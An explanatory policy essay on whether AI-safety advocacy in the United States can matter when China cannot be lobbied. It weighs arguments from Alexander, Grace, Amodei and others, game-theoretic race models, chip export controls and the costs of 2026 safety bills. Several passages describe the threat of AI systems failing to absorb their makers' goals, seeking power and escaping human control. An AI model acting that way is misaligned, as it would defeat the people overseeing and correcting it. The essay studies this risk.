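# China, AI risk and the limits of domestic advocacy: whether restraint by democracies can still matter

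## The problem: a movement that can reach some governments and not others

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety advocates are citizens, researchers and organisations who try to make governments and companies develop AI more slowly or carefully. Most of their advocacy is domestic, meaning that they try to change their own government's policy through votes, courts, the press, lobbying or protest. The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. Citizens can vote the government out, organise against its policies and criticise them freely in print in the United States, but not in China.

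A well-known objection to domestic advocacy for AI restraint is that its success would do harm, because it slows only the countries that allow it. On this reasoning, if campaigners succeed in Washington and London but cannot even begin in Beijing, a government they had no way to influence will still develop the technology, perhaps a little later.

Beijing has no voters to persuade, but the objection holds only if China wants the technology enough to carry on alone and is close enough behind to overtake during the delay. A Chinese success must also be worse than an American one, and there must be no other way to influence Beijing, whether through its own scientists and officials or through an offer from abroad. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about each of these conditions.

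### How the objection entered the AI debate

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) also released as audio. He began by noting that the people who feared AI and the people who built it moved in the same circles and often worked at the same companies, as if Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties. He asked why those who feared AI didn't agitate for regulation, as environmentalists do. Even clumsy rules might work, he suggested, since European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had more or less stopped those industries.

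Alexander's biggest worry about that plan was China, where American regulations do not apply. He asked whether his readers would prefer superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. The dates were illustrative. His point was that each round of obstruction delays superintelligence by a few years but leaves it to be built by someone the obstructors like less. He thought an agreement with China was possible but really hard, though it might be no harder than the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe.

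Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), separating two worries within the objection. The first is that if the careful country slows down, the world's survival will depend on the competence of a less careful one. The second is that the winner's values will shape whatever future is left. She noted that the same reasoning applies between companies, where criticism discourages the most careful ones first. She also argued that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies, and she disputed the premise that the countries are in an arms race.

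The objection has persisted. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it more strongly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Alexander himself moved away from it, and by November 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he judged the effect of safety rules on the race "too small to matter".

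### How one country's AI can endanger another

Much of the damage from dangerous AI would cross borders, so this is more than an ordinary dispute about industrial competition.

The first risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing in their goals line by line. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that a system can fail to absorb the goals its makers specified, and that power is useful for almost any goal, including a wrong one that looks harmless. Alignment is the work of getting a system to act as its designers and users intend. Because borders offer no protection if alignment fails, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a public cost, which falls on the developer and its rival alike.

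AI can be misused without malfunctioning, since a perfectly obedient system can obey a dictator or a small group that has gained control of it. Hawks tend to overlook Katzke and Futerman's point that the few Americans in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the country would have over China, which would make a coup much easier.

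A race to build AGI could also start a war over military advantage, even if every AI followed its instructions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can hit back after an attack. AI that could find an enemy's submarines and missiles would weaken that deterrence, and its owner could strike first with less fear of retaliation. A rival who saw this coming would have a motive to attack the data centres before the work was finished. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to permit world domination. They doubt that a small lead would be enough, but a frightened government might attack without waiting to find out whether they are right.

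### Three kinds of restraint

"Slowing down" can mean three different policies, and people in this debate often attack one while their opponents defend another. A law might, for example, forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models).

Under unilateral restraint, Congress passes the law and it binds American companies at once, whatever China does. Under conditional restraint, Congress passes the same law, but it takes effect only when Beijing enacts the same limit and lapses if Beijing drops it. Under mutual restraint, the two governments sign an agreement that sets the limit for both and lets each inspect the other's data centres.

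The conditional version gets the least attention. As Katzke and Futerman describe it, if one side credibly promises to hold back provided that the other does, the promise may be enough to persuade the other. The offer does not have to come from Washington. Grace observed that if only fear of China stops the United States from legislating, China is very well placed to propose that both slow down.

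An exchange from October 2025 shows this confusion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The statement named no country. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and, as Roussel and colleagues recount, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. That is a serious argument against the first version of the law, but it doesn't apply to the other two.

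### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation for why two governments that both fear a disaster would race towards it. The thought experiment originated in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation, according to its report *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two captured partners in crime each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet.

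Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing but first set it out as a game of this kind between two AI powers, A and B. The first number in each box is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of each power's payoffs matters, not their size.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it A's dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The table also illustrates the objection to domestic advocacy. If both sides are racing and a campaign persuades only A to stop, A's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 2 to 4.

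Racing may be more dangerous than this table allows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. This changes nothing, because 1 still beats the 0 a side gets by holding back while its rival races. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore not enough by itself to get two rivals out of a race. The payoff for racing alone matters more. They cut it from 4 to 3, on the ground that the winner may not achieve domination after all, and write that racing is then no longer dominant. That is true only in the strict sense, because racing now ties if the other side holds back and still wins if it doesn't, so a nervous government would go on racing. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint only in their last step, where they raise the reward for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would itself reduce the dangers.

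| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

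A sceptic about diplomacy will not accept that payoff of 5. Grace reaches the same kind of game without it by making the danger fall on the side that races too. In her version, a side loses one unit by building advanced AI, and if it builds alone it takes ten units from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed, in which case each side loses ten. Building alone is therefore worth −1 on average, because the builder loses one unit and then has even odds of gaining or losing ten. If neither builds, both get 0, and if both build, each can expect −6. A side that abstains while the other builds gets −10, through either conquest or destruction, so each side does best by doing what the other does.

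Grace acknowledges that she made these numbers up, and changing the odds of destruction changes the game. Below a 45 per cent chance of destruction, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45 and 90 per cent it is an assurance game, and above 90 per cent building is a mistake whatever the other side does. Her numbers also treat destruction as no worse than conquest. If it is ten times worse, the lower boundary drops from 45 per cent to about 8. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, close to that boundary. Which game a government faces therefore depends a good deal on how much worse than defeat it thinks extinction would be.

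There may also be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always careful earn 59 each, while two who always race each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Both do better if both race, unless the chance of ruin exceeds about 13 per cent. A government that expects large gains from AI and little danger therefore has no reason to want a way out of the race.

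An assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes, though distrust makes cooperation harder. But this does not fully answer the objection, because a country that holds back alone against a committed racer still gets the worst payoff, 0 in one version of the game and −10 in the other. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington regards the two outcomes as equally ruinous, it builds. Katzke and Futerman see a way out because the 20 per cent depends partly on what Beijing expects Washington to do.

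The model by Roussel and colleagues bears most directly on advocacy, because a government's choice in it depends on how harmful it believes losing control would be. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. A government that rates the harm of losing control at less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely will race whatever its rival does. Above about 8.9 times, it will pause even if its rival races. In between, it copies the rival. When one side is ahead, its thresholds fall and the follower's rise. This allows a case they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races to overtake it.

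In the model, both governments have the same estimate of that cost, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. But domestic advocacy produces differing beliefs if it reaches only one government. A campaign that made Washington, but not Beijing, more afraid of losing control could, in principle, push the United States past the upper threshold while China stayed under the lower one. If the same arguments also reached Chinese scientists and officials, both governments could end up in the middle range, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

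People who take the problem seriously have drawn three different conclusions. Some think the democracies must keep their lead, usually measured by how many months China's best models are behind theirs. Others think restraint at home is worthwhile whatever China does. A third group would accept only a mutual agreement with verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. These groups disagree about what influences the Chinese government and what it wants from AI, whether rivals respond to restraint with restraint, how fast China would catch up with a leader that slowed down, and whether anyone could verify an agreement.

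## The view that democracies must keep the lead

Some people who want democracies to stay ahead are very worried about AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, thinks AI could escape human control or help a terrorist make a plague, but he also thinks democracies would be wrong to stop building it. He made the case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and again that June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published between the two essays, describes one future in which America has a commanding lead and another in which China is level or nearly level.

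### From military power to chips

Amodei pictures advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and works many times faster than people. In the June essay, he writes that if the country had 100 million inhabitants, its owner could assign ten million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones. A nation three years behind, he suggests, might be like medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would make up the difference.

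Amodei also fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators depend on police and soldiers, who sometimes balk at orders. A government would no longer need their cooperation if its AI could read every message and its drones could follow every dissident. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. The Chinese people would probably suffer most, he writes, and they "have no voice in the actions of their government". A balance of power between countries would not protect them, since each government could still repress its own population.

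Amodei expects that if democracies stopped or slowed AI development, even by law, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because AI is worth too much to them and nobody could make them stop. He thinks an agreement on AI and biological weapons might be an exception, because dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

Amodei wants to slow the autocracies down, mainly through export controls, which are government limits on selling chips and chip-making machines abroad. He told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

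The democracies would do this as a coalition. They would share chips with each other and keep them from adversaries, agree on compatible safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and spread the economic gains. Amodei wants to keep making membership more attractive and staying outside less so. Countries that are not natural allies could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the present Chinese government could join only by giving up one of its methods of rule.

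Anthropic also expects a US lead to help with diplomacy. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In its favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and Washington uses that lead to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. The paper offers little evidence that Beijing would respond this way.

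### Rules at home, and where they stop

Someone can hold this view and still want strict regulation. In the interview with Schneider, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down "absolutely correct". But he distinguished the United States and China, which no authority can bind with the same law, from American AI companies. Congress can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with one law, so none of them loses to the others by obeying it.

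In his June essay he therefore calls for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

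These rules would restrain the release of a model more than the race to build the next one. The government could hold back a finished system, but only over those four dangers, and the proposal doesn't cap how much compute a company may use for training. In January Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He leaves room for tougher measures if AI comes to look more like nuclear material than an aeroplane. He told Schneider that people who want a pause first need to produce compelling evidence of the danger.

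He also wants limits on democratic governments, which he argues should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may be necessary against a foreign enemy, but would ban their use against Americans.

On this reasoning, domestic advocacy for restraint, such as a campaign in Washington for safety testing, does no harm as long as the resulting delay is shorter than the country's lead. In May 2026, however, Anthropic said that lead was "at least several months", and in July *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported the company's warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly. The six months of care in Amodei's example could use up most or all of a lead that small.

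### The same goal without the safety concerns

Senior figures in the Trump administration have wanted an American lead for other reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that the main danger to AI safety would come from allowing another country to set the world's standards. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies".

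Sacks and Amodei disagree about chips as well as rules. Sacks would count it a victory if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software, and he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than push China into making its own. Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. Their positions depend on whether they expect AI to be a very large industry, which would make Chinese customers worth having, or to decide wars soon, which would make chip sales to China weapons sales.

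Amodei and Trump draw opposite conclusions from being ahead. In Amodei's view, a lead lets democracies adopt safety rules without falling behind. When he called for new curbs on China in September 2026, Trump played down the need for regulation and pointed to America's advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026).

### The danger to the winner

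Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the country that wins, and they name Amodei among the advocates of racing. They point out that a lot of safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, and that this knowledge is of little use if competition keeps the developer from holding the model back. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it, and legislatures can't double their pace to match.

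Safe models would not be enough either. Obedient AI could still lead to a coup or a preventive war, and people might hand it more and more decisions because their competitors do, until nobody is really in charge.

This critique damages Sacks's position more than Amodei's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as a policy whose main aim is to go faster, but Amodei wants to delay China partly so that American companies can go slower. Anthropic shares some of their reasoning, warning in its paper that a neck-and-neck contest would push companies to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate.

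It is less clear whether a long lead would make everyone safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower more willing to race. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts the claim in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the 2028 paper. But the theoretical result he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not lengthening the leader's lead, so it doesn't settle the matter.

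Winning the race may also bring a smaller advantage than Amodei thinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that domination requires a large lead, and such a lead would be hard to keep. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where only level five stops the most capable governments, so spies could steal the leader's best model. Sabotage or an attack on the data centres could also wipe out a lead. Amodei thinks leads could grow quickly once each generation of AI designs the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a rapid process would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

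Ding doubts that armies could use the technology quickly. Anthropic says that a government could turn a new AI capability into a military one "in weeks, not years". Ding's research found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Hacking looks like an exception, because it needs no new factories or vehicles. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The electricity precedent is harder to dismiss for most other kinds of military power.

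The plan depends heavily on this timing. Amodei conceded to Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thought the decisive period would come by 2030 at the latest. If AI takes longer than that to change the balance of power, export controls will have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and achieved little else. Slow adoption would also make a Chinese lead less frightening, at least for other countries, and weaken the case for racing.

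Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that such certainty is unrealistic and that a rival is less likely to race if the other side isn't racing. Amodei assumes that China would carry on regardless. Neither side can settle the disagreement by argument, because it depends on what Beijing wants and how it responds.

### How defence looks from Beijing

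A security dilemma arises when one country arms in self-defence and its rival arms in response because it can't tell whether the first is preparing to attack. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, saw this danger in AI and warned that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, complains that Amodei never discusses the problem. It also accuses him of confusing autocracy with aggression, when a government can treat its own people terribly without threatening other countries.

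A Chinese official could reasonably read Amodei's January essay as a threat. Amodei recommends helping democratic intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He means to prevent tyranny, but China's ruling party would see his proposals as a plan to remove it from power.

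American rhetoric may already have weakened the people in China who want more caution. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said the line made it very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the effect a security dilemma would produce.

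Anthropic's best reply is that China launched its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the United States restricted sales, so the restrictions can't have caused them. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks China would lose interest if left alone. It is weaker as evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, because a government might want its own chips for many other reasons. Amodei could add that a country takes a great risk by relying on a powerful rival's good intentions.

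By September 2026 Amodei was asking for both a wider American lead and cooperation from China, which are hard to combine. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, quotes a new essay in which he hoped to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also acknowledged that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. An industry commentator told the newspaper that this was contradictory, and China's foreign ministry also objected. The two aims don't strictly contradict each other, since Amodei thinks a lead gives Washington bargaining power, but he is asking Beijing to cooperate with a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

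### Who gains from the argument

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before the race to build chatbots. Transformer traces the argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. When a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, proposed making companies safety-test their most powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

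Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it has backed state laws on AI transparency and is asking for a regulator that could block its own products. Its critics see self-interest in its support for chip controls. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that selling chips to China is bad for Anthropic, not for the country. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. Chip controls would protect Anthropic's business by weakening those competitors. Anthropic also sells to the American military, under a contract worth up to $200 million.

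A company can profit from a true argument, so none of this refutes Amodei. A fairer test is whether he is as specific about the burdens on his own industry as about the burdens on China. He is specific about testing, but much vaguer about using the lead to proceed more carefully, which sets his position apart from a plain race. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic asks Washington to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies copying American models and promote American AI abroad. None of those measures would require an American company to slow down once it had the lead.

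## The view that restraint at home matters whatever China does

Some people think the United States should restrain its AI companies even if China never restrains its own. They give four reasons. First, the leading country creates most of the danger, so slowing it makes everyone safer. Second, China learns from American advances, so slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too. Third, the safety rules that American politicians have proposed are too light to erase a lead. Fourth, visible caution in Washington helps people in Beijing who argue for caution there.

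People mostly use these reasons to defend testing, disclosure and outside audits whatever China does. Almost nobody uses them to defend a full unilateral halt to training frontier models. Even the campaign group PauseAI, in a passage Alexander quotes, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

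### Technologies that people chose not to build

The objection to restraint assumes that somebody will always build a valuable technology. Grace answers with a list of technologies that people have held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Worries about safety or ethics have slowed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and later accepted lasting limits. Some useful discoveries go undeveloped even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

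Grace's most relevant examples are human cloning and genetic engineering, which could make a country more competitive. Countries with very different politics have barely pursued them, even though they never explicitly agreed to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist for editing the genes of babies. Grace concludes that governments can become similarly cautious without an agreement, because they have similar interests or because norms spread between them.

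Grace's list shows that profit doesn't make a technology inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about military rivals. A lead in fracking doesn't threaten other countries, and a country that genetically enhanced its children would wait decades for any advantage. Grace also lists nuclear weapons, which the great powers built anyway.

Alexander makes a different argument against the idea of a race in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Every developed country ended up with electricity and cars, whoever "won" the race to develop them. He thinks a short lead would be decisive only if AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond its rivals, and in that case its makers would have almost no time to correct it. Somebody who dismisses the danger because AI is an ordinary technology therefore can't also claim that a short delay would be a catastrophe. This argument works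 well against people who hold both beliefs, but not against Amodei, who takes the danger seriously and thinks a gradual lead could be decisive too.

### Slowing the country in front

The leader reaches each dangerous capability first, so its restraint delays the danger only until the follower catches up. If the United States stopped just short of a dangerous model while China was eight months behind, the danger would come from China instead, eight months later, or longer if China progressed more slowly without American work to learn from.

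Grace thinks even a short delay is valuable, because safety researchers would get more done and both public opinion and relations between governments can change quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom she quotes, is gloomier and expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.

Grace makes a stronger argument with a model in which two rivals divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, the rival puts no effort into safety, and unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying the world and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If you devote everything to safety, your chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of your safety work also protects the rival's AI, and safety is still the better choice in the model.

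In a rough version of Grace's calculation, if both sides race, the winner's AI has a 14 per cent chance of turning out badly, whoever wins. If you choose safety, the rival is certain to win, but your safety research cuts that chance to about 7 per cent. Grace also assumes a 5 per cent chance that the rival wastes the benefits of a safe AI, which is too small to cancel the gain from choosing safety.

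The result depends on the rival using the country's safety research. By the same rough calculation, racing becomes the better choice if less than about a sixth of that research carries over to the rival. In the model, a country also benefits from moving its effort into safety, but not from simply stopping, because a government that closed its AI laboratories would have no new safety research to pass on.

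Alexander thinks that most AI advances in the United States or China soon spread to the other country or are stolen by it. American legislators are also worried about copying. In July 2026, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) announced a measure against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. If Chinese companies rely on such copying, slower American progress leaves them less to copy.

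China wouldn't stop, however. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that China already leads in electric cars and solar panels, and expresses doubt that theft drives its AI progress. How much an American slowdown would slow China depends on how long China would take to catch up. Alexander's case also contains a tension, because he praises safety laws for making companies guard their models against Chinese spies. Better security would protect America's lead, but it would also make China's pace depend less on America's.

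### What the safety laws cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated in November 2025 that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the cost of three proposals: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill drafted by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Broadly, they would make the largest developers publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow. The developers would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if any could.

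Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets that Alexander guessed at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He estimated that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent in all. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be the next demands. If training costs 2 per cent more, a tenfold advantage shrinks to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02).

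That loss would shorten the American lead by three to six days, if a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years and equal percentage increases in compute add equal amounts of time. Selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such sales could cut the American advantage to about two to one.

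The Strange Loop Canon blogger accepts most of these points but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a company can't isolate safety work from the rest of its business, because every additional approval slows everyone else down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he thinks it burdens the business far more than that share suggests. Compliance work might also put off the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire. Rules tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. And China could abandon its present strategy, which Alexander describes as following closely and winning on applications, as soon as its leaders decided that superintelligence mattered.

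This reply weakens Alexander's number more than his conclusion. The Facebook example shows that lawyers can cost more than their salaries, but not how much more. On hiring, a reader answered that the strong researchers he knew mostly wanted AI built with care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. If Beijing changed its strategy, each day lost to American rules would matter more, but the number of days lost wouldn't increase.

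Alexander considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such burdens. Training costs would then double, the advantage would fall to five to one, and the United States would lose roughly four to seven months, which would be serious because its lead may be only several months. But publishing a policy and running some tests would hardly double the cost of training, and the blogger concedes that most current proposals don't yet do such harm. Of the four arguments, this one holds up best against the blogger's reply, as long as it is confined to laws like SB 53 and RAISE. The reply largely fails to address the arguments about the value of delay and the effect of American caution on Beijing, but those have weaknesses of their own.

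### How the 2026 proposals change the sum

Alexander's list was already incomplete when he made it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported in October 2025. He expected outside audits to come later, but within about a year OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

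Audits fit his estimate reasonably well. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly outside audit only of developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. An auditor can examine such a company while it trains its next model. Waiting for permission is different because it delays the developer, and the length of the delay may have little to do with the price of the test.

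The Trump administration supplied an example, despite its earlier opposition to regulation. Its June 2026 order set up a 30-day review before release, which Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described as voluntary, with no power to block a launch. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. That 12-day delay is at least twice the total loss implied by Alexander's 2 per cent.

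A late release doesn't always slow research, however. OpenAI could keep developing GPT-5.6's successor while customers waited. A fixed 30-day wait before each release would also set the country back only a month in total, however many models it released, because each would come out a month later than it otherwise would have. The waits would add up only if a company needed approval before using one model to build the next. If the waits did delay development, 30 days would reduce the lead as much as a 10 to 20 per cent rise in training costs, by Alexander's own conversion.

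A factory can't use a model that the government hasn't cleared, so holding back releases also weakens another part of his defence. He argued that safety rules affect the making of models, where America is strong, but not their use in factories, schools and armies, where China hopes to win.

Some proposals limit how long testing can delay a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, must evaluate every frontier model before release. The office couldn't block a model, and the company could launch it if the evaluation missed a deadline. But under this rule, an understaffed office would let dangerous models through.

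The bills before Congress by December 2026 go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside companies to examine models before even internal use. It would also let the testing office limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much a company puts into developing them.

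A loose cap on growth might not slow American AI at all, while a tight one could come close to the unilateral halt that almost nobody defends. Alexander allowed that the China objection would become relevant if rules grew strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps around the time China solved its chip shortage in the 2030s. The SAFE AI Act would let officials impose such rules much sooner, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Its supporters therefore can't rely on his 2 per cent figure. They need to show that the extra safety is worth the delay, or make the tightest limits conditional on China accepting them too.

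### An example to Beijing

Alexander also argues that China is having the same debate. Chinese officials who want more caution face colleagues who say that America will race ahead, and American restraint might give those officials a better answer. The complaint about American rhetoric at the Shanghai meeting concerned the reverse effect, in which such rhetoric makes caution harder to defend in China.

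Evidence from late 2026 shows Chinese caution about AI, but not that America caused it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China, but policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks. When Amodei proposed worldwide pacing that September, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Yet Beijing also released an updated framework for AI risks. The argument from example depends only on independent steps like this, not on Chinese consent to an American plan.

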